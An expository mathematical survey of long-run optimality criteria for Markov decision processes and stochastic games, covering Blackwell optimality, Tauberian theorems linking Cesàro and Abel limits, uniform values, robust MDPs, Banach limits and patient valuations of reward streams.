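Veinott ordered these criteria by level, starting at −1. Level −1 is average optimality, level 0 is bias optimality, and each further level takes one more term of the expansion into account. Jonsson (2017) notes that Blackwell's "near optimality", Lippman's "1-optimality" and the more recent "0-discount optimality" are the same as bias optimality. Boone and Tuynman obtain each higher term by changing the sign of the previous one, treating the result as a reward, and computing its bias.

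Veinott proved that a policy optimal at the level equal to the number of states is Blackwell optimal, so only finitely many levels are useful. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, show that for n states and integer rewards of absolute value at most W, a level of order √(n(1 + log W)) is enough.

A strict order of priority makes the criteria sensitive to tiny differences. Boone and Tuynman compare a policy that has an average of 2 and a good early reward with one that has an average of 2 + θ and a poor early reward. The first is better if θ is 0, because of its bias, but the second is better if θ is positive, however small. An agent that estimates θ from noisy rewards can never be certain that θ is exactly 0, so it may settle on the right policy without ever being able to confirm that the policy is right.

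### How close to 1 is close enough?

We could find a Blackwell optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem if we knew how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that is optimal for γ is Blackwell optimal. In their three-action example, the threshold is 3/4, not 1/2, because a₃ is also optimal at γ = 3/4. They argue that earlier work often confused these two numbers.

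They also prove a general upper bound on the threshold, but it is very close to 1. For two states, no chance moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the bound is 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which makes 1/(1−γ) about 26 million, while the one-trip robot's whole cycle takes two steps.

Some problems need a discount factor very close to 1. One construction by Allamigeon and colleagues amounts to a lottery. The agent can wait and earn nothing, or pay 1 for a ticket. A ticket wins if six draws in a row succeed, each with probability 1/10, and a winner earns 1 at every step from then on. After any failed draw, the agent returns to the start. An agent that keeps buying tickets eventually wins with probability 1, so its average is 1, compared with 0 for waiting forever, but it spends an average of a million on tickets before it wins.

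A discounting agent buys tickets only if γ⁶/(1−γ) is more than a million, which requires γ above about 0.999999. At γ = 0.9999 it waits forever and gets the worse of the two averages. Each additional draw multiplies the required 1/(1−γ) by about ten.

Average optimality is much easier to reach without chance moves. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a bound by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson for n states and rewards of size at most W, which shows that 1/(1−γ) > 8Wn³ is enough. For seven states and rewards of size at most 1, the threshold is 2,744. Even without chance moves, Blackwell optimality can require a far larger 1/(1−γ), which grows faster than any power of n in the worst known examples.

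## Do the two limits agree when the agent optimises?

For a single bounded stream, the long-run average and the Abel limit cannot differ, by the Hardy–Littlewood theorem. But when an agent can choose among streams, one may be best for a horizon of 100 steps, another for 1,000 steps and a third for γ = 0.99. The best achievable average therefore need not follow the averages of any one stream as the horizon grows. In a finite MDP the two limits still agree, because a single stationary policy is close to optimal for every long horizon. With infinitely many states, or with an opponent and a hidden state, the two limits can differ or fail to exist.

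### Zeros, then ones, then zeros

Suppose an agent picks a whole number n at the start. It then receives n zeros, n ones, and zeros forever after.

When N is even, the agent gets the best average over N steps by picking n = N/2, so that the ones end exactly at step N and make up half of its rewards. No other choice does better, because there are only n ones and they don't start until step n + 1. When N is odd, the best average is (N−1)/(2N). The best average therefore tends to 1/2 as N grows.

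For a discounting agent, the stream has the Abel mean γⁿ − γ²ⁿ, which is the weight on the block of ones. As with the blocks of 0s that start at step k!, this weight is at most 1/4, reached when γⁿ = 1/2. The agent therefore does best with the n that brings γⁿ closest to 1/2, which is n = 69 at γ = 0.99. The best Abel mean tends to 1/4 as γ approaches 1.

Every reward stream available to the agent ends in zeros, so the best long-run average is 0. The discounted values, however, tend to 1/4, and the finite-horizon values tend to 1/2.

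The limit of the best discounted average can never exceed the limit of the best N-step average. Write v_N for the best average over N steps. The Abel mean of any stream is a weighted average of its Cesàro means, and the N-step Cesàro mean is at most v_N, so the best Abel mean is at most the same weighted average of the values v_N. Renault credits the resulting inequality between the upper limits to Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin. The N-step limit can be larger because an agent that knows N can tailor its stream to that N, while a discounting agent has to choose one stream for a range of horizons.

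According to *Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* (2010), the best play over 2n steps in Lehrer and Sorin's own 1992 example also earns n zeros and then n ones. Renault adapts the example to a problem in which the agent chooses a speed once and then moves steadily from position 0 towards position 1. The reward is 1 between positions 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 below 1/4 or above 3/4. For a horizon of N steps, the agent can choose the speed that brings it to 2/3 at the last step, which gives an average of at least 1/2. But any positive speed eventually takes it past the rewarding positions, and at speed 0 it never reaches them.

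### The Lehrer–Sorin theorem

Lehrer and Sorin found a condition that excludes such cases. They considered problems with any set of states, in which the agent moves at each step to a new state from an allowed set and collects a bounded reward. Chance moves are covered if we treat probability distributions over the original states as the states. Let v_N(z) be the best N-step average from state z. They proved that if v_N(z) converges to v(z) uniformly over all starting states, then the best Abel means also converge to v(z) uniformly, and vice versa.

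"Uniformly" means that for every ε > 0 there is one horizon beyond which v_N(z) is within ε of v(z) for every z. In the problem with zeros and ones, the best k-step average from the state with k ones still to come is 1, but the limit is 0. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no single horizon works for all states.

*A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) extends the theorem to continuous time with much the same proof. The sketch below gives their argument for discrete steps and rewards between 0 and 1. First, the limit value v can't rise along a play. If the agent can get from z to z′ in s steps, then v(z) is at least v(z′), because the s steps are a negligible share of a long horizon.

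Suppose first that v_N converges uniformly to v. We have already seen that the discounted values can't end up above v. To show that they don't end up below it, take a play from z whose average over a large number of steps N is at least v(z) − δ. Look at it after s steps, where s is between εN and (1−ε)N. By uniform convergence, the remaining steps average at most δ more than the limit value of the state reached, which is no higher than v(z). So the first s steps must have averaged at least

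v(z) − 2δN/s ≥ v(z) − 2δ/ε,

and this is at least v(z) − ε if δ = ε²/2. The play therefore has a good running average over almost its whole length. Now choose γ so that 1/(1−γ) = N√ε. With ε = 0.01, about 99.5% of the weight in the Abel mean falls on Cesàro means between N/100 and 0.99N steps. All of these are good, so the Abel mean is good too.

This argument fails for the zeros and ones. The best play for 1,000 steps averages 0 over the first 500, then earns 1 on each of the next 500, starting from a state whose limit value is 0. *Asymptotic properties of optimal trajectories in dynamic programming* gives the step that fails here as a separate theorem: under uniform convergence, the running average stays close to v(z) along every play that is nearly optimal for a long horizon.

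For the other direction, suppose that the discounted values converge uniformly to w, but some play from z averages more than w(z) + ε over a very long horizon. Let L be the last step at which its running average is below w(z) + ε/2. Every stretch that starts right after L averages at least w(z) + ε/2, and a substantial share of the horizon is left after L because a running average takes time to climb. An agent starting from the state at step L could therefore get an Abel mean close to w(z) + ε/2 or higher, at a γ fixed in advance. But the limit value there is at most w(z), which contradicts uniform convergence. So v_N can't exceed w by much.

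The best N-step mean also cannot fall far below w. Let γ = 1 − 1/N, and take a play whose Abel mean is close to w(z). The Abel mean is a weighted average of the play's Cesàro means. None of the long ones is much above w(z), so any group of them with substantial weight must include one that is not much below. The means between (1−ε)N and N steps have a combined weight of at least ε/(2e), which is enough if the other errors are small compared with ε². The mean after N steps differs from each of these by at most about ε, so it is not much below w(z) either.

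The requirement that convergence be uniform is easy to overlook. Oliu Barton and Vigeral believe that two results in a 1998 paper by Mariko Arisawa are incorrect because they assume convergence only at each starting point separately. In *Asymptotic properties in dynamic programming* (1993), Monderer and Sorin generalise the Lehrer–Sorin theorem from discount weights to other ways of weighting the steps.

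### One policy for every long horizon

Even when the two limits agree, the agent may need to know the horizon to achieve them. A problem has a uniform value v if v_N tends to v and, for every ε > 0, one policy averages at least v − ε over every sufficiently long horizon. Renault describes the difference between having a limit and having a uniform value as the difference between a long horizon that the agent knows and one that it doesn't. A uniform value exists exactly when the best lower average equals the limit of v_N. In the problem with zeros and ones, v_N tends to 1/2 but the best lower average is 0, so there is no uniform value.

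If a problem has a uniform value v, its discounted values also tend to v as γ tends to 1. A policy that averages at least v − ε over all long horizons has an Abel mean of at least nearly v − ε for every γ close to 1, and no policy has an Abel mean much above v for such γ.

The converse fails. Renault's counterexample works with the doubling-block stream, whose upper Abel limit is about 0.503. At each step the agent can wait and earn exactly that limit, or start the stream, after which it has no more choices. When γ is close to 1, starting the stream is hardly ever better than waiting, and never by much. The discounted values tend to 0.503, and waiting forever is nearly optimal for every γ close to 1. But an agent that knows N can start the stream at the right moment for the horizon to end just after a block of 1s. Its best average keeps moving between about 0.56 and 0.67. (The Lehrer–Sorin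 theorem doesn't apply, because the discounted values never converge from states inside the stream.)

In 1987 Jean-François Mertens asked whether uniform convergence of v_N is enough for a uniform value to exist. Dov Monderer and Sorin gave a counterexample in 1993, and Lehrer and Monderer gave another in 1994.

In the proof sketch above, a nearly optimal play for horizon N has a good running average only from about step εN onwards. This seems to be the difficulty for an agent that doesn't know its horizon. It might try to follow a good play for 1,000 steps, then one for a million steps, and so on. But if the first 1% of the million-step play earns nothing, those 10,000 steps cut the average from the first 1,000 to one eleventh of its value. Using many shorter plays in between may not help, since each can leave the agent in a slightly worse state.

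Renault gives a sufficient condition for a uniform value. Suppose the agent moves for m steps without being scored, and is then scored by its lowest running average over the next n steps, so that a bad beginning to those n steps counts against it. For each m and n, the best possible score is a function of the starting state. The problem has a uniform value if, for every ε > 0, finitely many of these functions approximate all the others to within ε at every state.

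A version that is easier to check uses distances between states. It requires three things:

- For every ε, finitely many states suffice to have one within ε of any state.
- The reward is uniformly continuous, so nearby states have similar rewards.
- If two agents start at some distance from each other, then whatever the first does, the second can respond without the distance growing.

Renault's speed problem meets the first two requirements but not the third, because two agents with slightly different speeds move further apart over time. Every MDP with finitely many states has a uniform value by this argument, whatever its set of actions. Renault extends the result to finite-state POMDPs in which the agent can randomise.

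The general condition is sufficient but not necessary. The stream 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... has a long-run average of 1/2, and this is also its uniform value because the agent has no choices to make. The stream violates the condition because it contains runs of 1s of every length, so for any n, an agent that could skip ahead could average 1 over n steps.

*Percolation Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a uniform value exists for a class of problems in a random environment with infinitely many states. In the case where the agent can never turn back, the proof has the agent follow a policy that is optimal over 1 step, then one that is optimal over 2 steps, then 3, and so on. After n blocks it has taken n(n+1)/2 steps, so an unfinished block of at most n + 1 steps hardly affects the average. This works because the limit value is the same from every state, so no block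 can leave the agent permanently worse off, as the first choice of n does in the problem with zeros and ones.

### Playing against an opponent

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players choose actions at each step, and the state and both actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved that with finitely many states and actions, the discounted values and the N-step values tend to the same limit. Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that this limit is a uniform value, meaning that for every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that guarantees the limit to within ε in every sufficiently long game.

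Stationary strategies aren't enough for this. In the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, the opponent secretly picks 0 or 1 at each step. While the agent continues, it earns the number picked. If it stops, it earns 1 forever if the opponent picked 0 at that step, and 0 forever otherwise. The opponent can hold the agent to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at each step.

No stationary policy guarantees the agent a long-run average above 0. If the agent never stops, the opponent can hold the average to 0 by picking 0 every time. If it stops with some fixed positive probability at each step, the opponent can do so by picking 1 every time, because the agent eventually stops on a 1. For γ close to 1, the discounted game has an optimal stationary policy that stops with a probability of about 1 − γ at each step. This policy guarantees an Abel mean of 1/2 but a long-run average of only 0.

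David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the problem in 1968 with a policy that depends on the opponent's past picks. Let k be the number of 1s minus the number of 0s that the opponent has picked so far. If the agent stops with probability 1/(k+100)² at each step, it secures at least 0.495. Against an opponent that always picks 0, the stopping probability rises to 1 by step 100, so the agent is certain to stop on a 0. If the opponent always picks 1, the agent has a 99% chance of never stopping and continuing to earn 1. An opponent that alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, holds the agent to exactly 0.495. Replacing 100 with a larger number brings the guarantee closer to 1/2.

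*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) shows that a uniform value also helps players who aren't sure how much they care about the future. The result covers all weights that add up to 1 and never increase over time, including Cesàro and Abel weights. If a game has a uniform value, then for every ε there is a δ such that, whatever the original weights, changing them by less than δ changes the value by less than ε. Each player also has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all weights in a small enough neighbourhood. In some games, including the Big Match, such a strategy may have to depend on the past, although for any fixed weights a strategy needs only the step number and the current state.

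The Lehrer–Sorin theorem also extends to games. Khlopin (2014) proves this under weak assumptions in *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games*. Khlopin's later work assumes only the dynamic programming principle, which lets us find the value of a long game by solving its first stretch with the value of the remaining game as a final reward. That work also shows that if the discounted values converge uniformly and one strategy is optimal in the limit for all γ close to 1, then the same strategy is optimal in the limit for all long horizons. The converse also holds. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) derives the original theorem from the fact that changing all future values by at most d changes the present value by at most d.

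These theorems show that the two limits agree if one of them exists uniformly, but not that either exists. *Recursive games* (2015) proves that uniform convergence is enough for a uniform value in recursive games, where players earn nothing until the game reaches a final state. So the answer to Mertens's question is yes for these games.

### A game whose values never converge

Mertens also conjectured that both limits exist and agree in every finite zero-sum repeated game, even if the players see only signals about the state. Ziliotto (2013) disproved this in *Zero-sum repeated games* with a seven-state game in which the players take turns, see each other's actions and rewards, and have the same information.

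The game has two sides. On the low side, every step gives a reward of 0 and the maximiser is in control. On the high side, every step gives a reward of 1 and the minimiser is in control. At each step, the player in control either waits and tosses a fair coin or tries to cross to the other side. After n heads in a row, the maximiser's attempt fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the game then stays on the low side forever. Longer runs make crossing safer, but n heads in a row take 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 tosses on average. The minimiser faces the same trade-off, except that only every second head reduces the risk. The minimiser's possible risks are therefore 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, while the maximiser can also choose 1/2, 1/8 and so on.

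For γ close to 1, the cost of aiming for a risk of r is roughly

r + 2(1−γ)/r,

where the second term is the discount weight that the player uses up while waiting. The ideal risk is r = √(2(1−γ)), which makes the two terms equal and the total cost 2r. The value of the game is approximately the minimiser's cost divided by the sum of both players' costs.

If 1−γ is 1/512, the ideal risk is 1/16, which both players can choose. Along the sequence 1/512, 1/8,192, ..., the two players' costs are equal in the limit and the value tends to 1/2. If 1−γ is 1/2,048, the ideal risk is 1/32, which only the maximiser can choose. The minimiser must choose half or twice the ideal risk r, and either choice gives a cost of 2.5r instead of 2r. Along the sequence 1/2,048, 1/32,768, ..., the value tends to 2.5/4.5 = 5/9. The discounted values keep oscillating between 1/2 and 5/9, with a full cycle each time 1/(1−γ)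 grows sixteenfold.

Making the possible risks sparser widens the swing. If only every fifth head helps the maximiser and every tenth helps the minimiser, the discounted values keep returning to near 1/2 and near 0.94. Ziliotto proves that with sufficiently sparse risks the N-step values don't converge either. Khlopin's theorem implies the same for the original game. The values there change little between similar beliefs about the state, so if the N-step values converged from every starting belief, they would converge uniformly, and so would the discounted values.

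When all sets are finite, this requires both an opponent and a hidden state. Mertens and Neyman's theorem rules it out when both players see the state, and Renault's rules it out when there is no opponent. Some games with both features still have a uniform value. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) proves this under a condition that makes the influence of the starting belief fade over time. The proof approximates the hidden game by finite games with a visible state, to which Mertens and Neyman's theorem applies.

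### Robust MDPs near γ = 1

In some problems the discounted values converge, but the best policy keeps changing as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, found this in robust MDPs, where an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. They first assume that the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, from a compact set. Under this assumption, some deterministic stationary policy has the best worst-case average, and the best worst-case Abel means converge to that average.

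Their example of changing policies builds on a problem with a single action. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and can move to a permanent reward of −1 or a permanent reward of 0. The adversary chooses the probability α of leaving at each step, and can make the probability of moving to −1 as high as α(1−α), so an agent that leaves ends up at −1 with probability up to 1−α. A smaller α makes this outcome more likely but delays it, and at α = 0 it never happens. The worst-case average is −1, but no choice of α attains it. Against a discounting agent, the adversary's best α is close to √(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.09 and gives an Abel mean of −0.82, and at γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.01 and gives −0.98.

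Now suppose the agent has two actions, with slightly different constraints on the adversary. Grand-Clément and colleagues represent these constraints as two curves that cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. As γ rises towards 1, the adversary's best α approaches 0 and passes one crossing after another. The better action changes at each crossing, so neither action is optimal for all γ close to 1 and no policy is Blackwell optimal.

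This does little harm to the agent, because the reward lost by choosing the wrong action shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The worst-case Abel mean of each action has a limit, and the two limits must be equal because the two means are equal infinitely often as γ approaches 1. More generally, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some stationary policy comes within any ε > 0 of the best Abel mean for all γ close enough to 1, and that a deterministic stationary policy has this property exactly when it is average-optimal.

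Requiring the adversary's set to be definable restores Blackwell optimality. A set is definable if we can describe it by an equation built from polynomials and exponentials, possibly with extra variables that we then eliminate. If a function of one variable is definable, we can cut its interval into finitely many pieces on which it is constant, strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The function sin(1/x) is not definable near 0 because it oscillates infinitely often there. Convex functions aren't always definable either. For example, the function that joins the points of x² at whole numbers by straight lines is convex, but it meets x² infinitely often without coinciding with it on any interval, which is impossible for two definable functions.

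If the adversary's set is definable, the worst-case discounted value of each stationary policy is a definable function of γ. The difference between two such values then keeps the same sign once γ is close enough to 1, so a Blackwell optimal policy exists for the same reason as in an ordinary finite MDP. Nearly all the sets researchers use in practice are definable, including those that limit the distance from an estimated distribution, measured by a standard norm, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the Wasserstein distance.

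Fewer guarantees hold if the adversary must choose for each state without knowing which action the agent will take. Even with sets bounded by finitely many flat faces, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist, because the best way to randomise can change with γ, as in the Big Match. An average-optimal policy may not exist either. If the adversary in the Big Match has to use the same probability at every step, stationary policies still guarantee only 0, but the agent can secure 1/2 by tossing a coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or never stop. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that, for some other robust MDPs, no policy based only on the step number and the current state is nearly optimal for all γ close to 1, but a policy with two memory states is.

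## Can every bounded stream be given a value?

Every bounded stream has a lower average, but lower averages aren't additive, and no regular table of weights gives every bounded stream a limit. The Hahn–Banach theorem proves that there are linear rules that give every bounded stream a value and match the long-run average whenever it exists, but it doesn't construct one. For any bounded stream whose averages don't converge, some of these rules give different values.

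### Extending the long-run average

The streams that have a long-run average form a linear space, because sums and multiples of such streams also have one. Suppose we add the doubling-block stream, g, to this space and give it a value c. Then for any stream x with a long-run average and any number t, linearity requires the value of x + tg to be the average of x plus tc.

We also want each stream's value to be at most its upper average. The upper average of x + tg is the average of x plus the upper average of tg, so we need tc to be at most the upper average of tg. This means c ≤ 2/3 when t is positive and c ≥ 1/3 when t is negative, so any c from 1/3 to 2/3 works.

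The choice of c restricts the values we can later give other streams. Let h be the stream with a reward of 1 at every step whose number starts with 2 in base 4, and 0 otherwise. Its lower and upper averages are 1/6 and 4/9. But the upper average of 2g + h is 3/2, so if we choose c = 2/3, the value of h can be at most 3/2 − 4/3 = 1/6. This equals the lower average of h, so its value must be exactly 1/6. In effect, choosing 2/3 for g amounts to using the Cesàro means only at the steps where a block of 1s in g ends, and at those steps the mean of h is close to 1/6.

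The Hahn–Banach theorem shows that such restrictions never rule out every value. Write p for the upper average and f for the values assigned so far. A value d for a new stream h must satisfy

f(x) + d ≤ p(x + h) and f(y) − d ≤ p(y − h)

for all streams x and y that already have values. So d has to be at least every f(y) − p(y − h) and at most every p(x + h) − f(x). Such a d exists because

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) ≤ p(x + y) ≤ p(x + h) + p(y − h).

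The last step uses the fact that the upper average of a sum is at most the sum of the upper averages.

There are uncountably many bounded streams, so we can't cover them all by adding one at a time in a sequence. The theorem uses the axiom of choice to complete the process. The resulting linear rule never gives a stream more than its upper average or, by a change of sign, less than its lower average. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, calls such a rule a patient valuation. Neyman starts the same argument from the multiples of a single stream to show that some patient valuation gives that stream its lower average and another gives it its upper average. Weighted averages of these two valuations give every value in between.

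### Banach limits

The same construction works with other upper bounds in place of the upper average. Sofi (2019), in *Banach limits*, uses the highest average over any n consecutive steps, wherever they start, and lets n grow. This leads to a Banach limit, which is a linear rule with three further properties:

- If no reward is negative, the value isn't negative.
- The stream 1, 1, 1, ... has the value 1.
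- Dropping the first reward doesn't change the value.

Stanisław Mazur announced that such rules exist, and Stefan Banach's book gave the first proof by the Hahn–Banach theorem, according to *Decomposition of the set of Banach limits into discrete and continuous subsets* (Avdeev, Semenov and colleagues, 2024).

Sometimes these properties determine the value. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... must have equal values, because dropping the first reward of one gives the other. They add up to 1, 1, 1, ..., so each is worth 1/2.

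A Banach limit need not agree with the long-run average. One example is a stream with k rewards of 1 starting at step 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and 0s elsewhere. After 2^k steps its rewards total only about k²/2, so its long-run average is 0. But it contains runs of 1s of every length. Sofi gives Louis Sucheston's formula for the values that Banach limits can assign to a stream. These values range from the lowest to the highest average over n consecutive steps, in the limit as n grows. For this stream the range is 0 to 1, so some Banach limit gives it the value 1.

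G. G. Lorentz proved that all Banach limits agree on a stream exactly when its averages over n consecutive steps approach one number uniformly as n grows, wherever the n steps start. This is stricter than having a long-run average. The stream of one 1, three 0s, five 1s, seven 0s and so on has a long-run average of 1/2, but Banach limits can give it any value from 0 to 1.

The difference matters if we use Banach limits to represent patience. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) studies a cautious agent that evaluates a stream with many discount factors and Banach limits, adds a penalty to each result based on how implausible the method is, and takes the minimum. Suppose the agent puts no penalty on any Banach limit. If we swap the 0s and 1s in the stream with runs starting at step 2^k, its long-run average becomes 1, but this agent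 values it at 0.

Every patient valuation is a Banach limit, and we can turn any Banach limit into a patient valuation by applying it to the Cesàro means C₁, C₂, C₃, ... instead of the rewards. Avdeev and colleagues study the Banach limits that this step leaves unchanged. These limits all give the doubling-block stream the value 1/2, as does the logarithmic mean. But they can give the stream with factorial stretches any value from 0 to 1, depending on which limit we choose.

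### No uniqueness and no formula

There are as many Banach limits as there are sets of real numbers. Avdeev and colleagues report that there are just as many Banach limits that averaging leaves unchanged, so adding this requirement still leaves far more than one rule.

We can't write down a Banach limit either. Most of ordinary analysis needs only ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and dependent choice, a weaker axiom that allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the ones before. But *Integration on the Surreals* (2022) explains that if ZF is consistent, it remains consistent when we add both dependent choice and the statement that no Banach limit exists. So we can't use ZF and dependent choice to prove that any particular formula defines a Banach limit.

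This also causes a problem when rewards are random. To take the expected value of a random stream, we need its value to be a measurable function of the stream, but Neyman notes that most patient valuations are not Borel measurable. Under further axioms, such as the continuum hypothesis, some patient valuations give the same answer whether we take the expectation before or after applying them. For other patient valuations, we can avoid the problem by first taking the expected reward at each step, which turns a policy into an ordinary stream.

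### Charges

We can also describe a patient valuation by a charge, which is a finitely additive probability measure on the steps. A charge gives each set of steps a weight from 0 to 1. The set of all steps has weight 1, and the weights of two sets that don't overlap add up to the weight of their union. The value of a stream of 0s and 1s is the weight of the steps with reward 1. For a stream with finitely many different rewards, we multiply each reward by the weight of its steps and add. We can approximate any other bounded stream by streams of this kind.

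Ordinary probability measures are also additive for infinitely many sets, so none of them can give every step the same weight, as Dong-Xuan and Bich point out. If that weight were 0, the total would be 0, and if it were positive, the total would be infinite. A charge can give each step a weight of 0 and all the steps together a weight of 1. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) call such charges diffuse in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*. Every patient valuation corresponds to exactly one diffuse charge, but many diffuse charges don't correspond to a patient valuation.

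A charge can agree with the long-run frequency of every set of steps that has one and still not be a patient valuation. *Lévy group and density measures* (Sleziak and Ziman, 2013) presents a counterexample by Martin Blümlinger. In a variant of it, the charge of a set is a Banach limit, over k, of the share of the steps from 4^k + 1 to 2·4^k that belong to the set. If the set has a long-run frequency, these shares tend to that frequency. But for the set of steps where the doubling-block stream earns 1, the shares tend to 1, so this charge gives the stream a value of 1, although the stream's upper average is 2/3.

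Sleziak and Ziman (2013), in *Range of density measures*, show that such charges can give a set any value from the highest frequency of any subset that has a frequency to the lowest frequency of any superset that has one. The doubling-block stream earns nothing while the step number doubles, so no subset of its rewarded steps can have a positive long-run frequency. By the same argument with 0s and 1s exchanged, any superset of the rewarded steps that has a frequency must have frequency 1. Such charges can therefore give the doubling-block stream any value from 0 to 1.

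### The time value of money principle

Such charges can violate what Neyman calls the time value of money principle. Under this principle, if the running total of one stream is never below that of another, the first stream is worth at least as much as the second. This is reasonable if rewards can be saved without loss, since an agent with the first stream could then set some aside to reproduce the second.

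The charge that gives the doubling-block stream a value of 1 breaks this principle. The stream 1, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, ... has a running total that is never lower than the doubling-block stream's, yet the charge gives it a value of only 3/4. For example, its total is 5.5 against 5 after 7 steps, and 23.5 against 21 after 31 steps.

Neyman defines a valuation as an additive rule that satisfies the principle and gives the stream 1, 1, 1, ... the value 1. The Cesàro mean for a fixed n, which is the running total after n steps divided by n, is a valuation. So is the Abel mean for a fixed γ, because it is a weighted average of Cesàro means.

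A valuation is patient if, for every n, it gives the value 1 to the stream of n zeros followed by 1s forever. Neyman proves that the patient valuations are exactly the linear rules whose values lie between the lower and the upper average. To see why the upper average is a bound, take a stream with upper average b whose rewards are at most B in size. For any ε > 0, there is a step n after which all its Cesàro means are below b + ε. Compare it with a second stream whose reward is B + ε for the first n steps and b + ε forever after. The second stream's running total is never below the first's, so it is worth at least as much. The first n steps don't affect a patient valuation, so the second stream is worth b + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the first stream is worth at most b. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the lower bound.

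For the converse, suppose that a linear rule gives each stream a value between its lower and upper averages. If the running total of stream x is never below that of stream y, then the Cesàro means of x − y are never negative. The lower average of x − y is therefore at least 0, and so is the value of x − y. By linearity, x is worth at least as much as y.

It isn't enough to require that receiving 1 at some step is worth at least as much as receiving it one step later. Let u and v be patient valuations that give the doubling-block stream the values 1/3 and 2/3. Define a new rule that applies u to the rewards at odd steps and v to the rewards at even steps, and takes the mean of the two results. This rule gives every single reward a weight of 0, so it satisfies the weaker requirement. Now let each reward of the doubling-block stream be followed immediately by an equal loss:

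1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1, ....

The running total is always 0 or 1, but the rule gives this stream the value (1/3 − 2/3)/2 = −1/6. Neyman uses this construction to show that the principle is a stronger condition.

At the other extreme, a valuation is impatient if the value of n zeros followed by 1s forever tends to 0 as n grows. Neyman proves that the impatient valuations are the weighted averages

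w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + ...

in which the weights are non-negative, never increase and add up to 1. Every valuation is a mixture of an impatient one and a patient one. We can find the patient share β from the values of n zeros followed by 1s forever, which tend to β as n grows. Neyman suggests such mixtures for problems like global warming, where a decision maker might want to give the very distant future 30% of the weight without specifying how that weight is spread.

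### One policy for every patient valuation

Patient valuations can rank the doubling-block stream differently against a constant reward of 1/2, because some give the stream a value above 1/2 and others a value below it. But Neyman proves that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a single stationary policy is optimal for every patient valuation of the stream of expected rewards.

Flesch and colleagues note that any Blackwell optimal stationary policy is optimal under every patient valuation. Its expected rewards have a long-run average g, so every patient valuation gives it the value g. We saw earlier that no policy in a finite MDP, even a history-dependent one, has an upper average above g. A patient valuation never exceeds the upper average, so it can't give any policy a value above g. The argument uses only the fact that g is the best average, so it also applies to any average-optimal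 stationary policy, even one that misses some early rewards.

The arbitrary choices in the Hahn–Banach construction therefore can't change the best value or make this policy suboptimal. They affect only the values of policies whose averages don't converge. For example, in the one-state model where the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1, different patient valuations assign different values to the policy that produces the doubling-block stream, but always choosing 1 is optimal under all of them.

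If the available streams don't come from a finite MDP, the choice of valuation can matter a great deal. Neyman considers the set of all streams of 1s and −1s with a lower average of −1 and an upper average of 1. For every patient valuation, the best value in this set is 1. To show this, Neyman uses an argument by Bruno Ziliotto that divides time into blocks, each vastly longer than everything before it, and assigns the blocks in turn to j groups. The weights of the groups add up to 1, so at least one group has a weight of at most 1/j. The stream that is −1 on that group and 1 elsewhere has a value of at least 1 − 2/j, and we can make j as large as we like. But the group with little weight depends on the valuation. No stream in the set is good for all patient valuations, because each stream gets the value −1 from at least one of them.

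Neyman also proves a version for agents that are only roughly patient. Two valuations are close if they give nearly the same weight to each step. All patient valuations give every step a weight of 0, so the Cesàro mean for large n and the Abel mean for γ near 1 are close to them. In a finite MDP, for any valuation and any ε > 0, some policy is within ε of the best value under every valuation sufficiently close to the given one.

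An example shows why it makes sense to accept a small loss here. Suppose an agent knows only that it is impatient and gives each step a weight below 0.01. It can receive 1 at every step, or it can choose a number k and receive 2 at the first step and at each of the first k even steps, and 0 otherwise. For any particular weights, a large enough k beats the constant stream, but by less than 0.02. If the weights turn out to be spread over a much longer period than the chosen k covers, the chosen stream is worth almost nothing. The constant stream is therefore the sensible choice, even though it is never exactly optimal.

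For mixtures of patient and impatient valuations, an exactly optimal policy need not exist. In an example from Flesch and colleagues, the agent earns 1 at each step until it switches. It earns 0 at the step when it switches and 3/2 at every step after that. Half of the valuation is patient, and the other half is the Abel mean with γ = 1/2. Switching at step n is worth 5/4 − 2^(−n)/4, while never switching is worth 1. Switching at any step is therefore better than never switching, but switching one step later is always better still.

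### The even-or-odd MDP

Neyman's theorem does not cover diffuse charges that violate the time value of money principle. Flesch and colleagues show that for some of these charges, an agent has no optimal policy, even in a deterministic MDP with three states.

The agent starts in state 1 and has two actions there. Action T earns 1 and leads to state 2, where the agent earns 0 and returns to state 1. Action B earns 0 and leads to state 3, where the agent earns 1 and returns to state 1. In each pair of steps, the agent therefore chooses whether to earn its 1 at the odd step or the even one. Every policy has a long-run average of 1/2, so every patient valuation gives all policies the same value.

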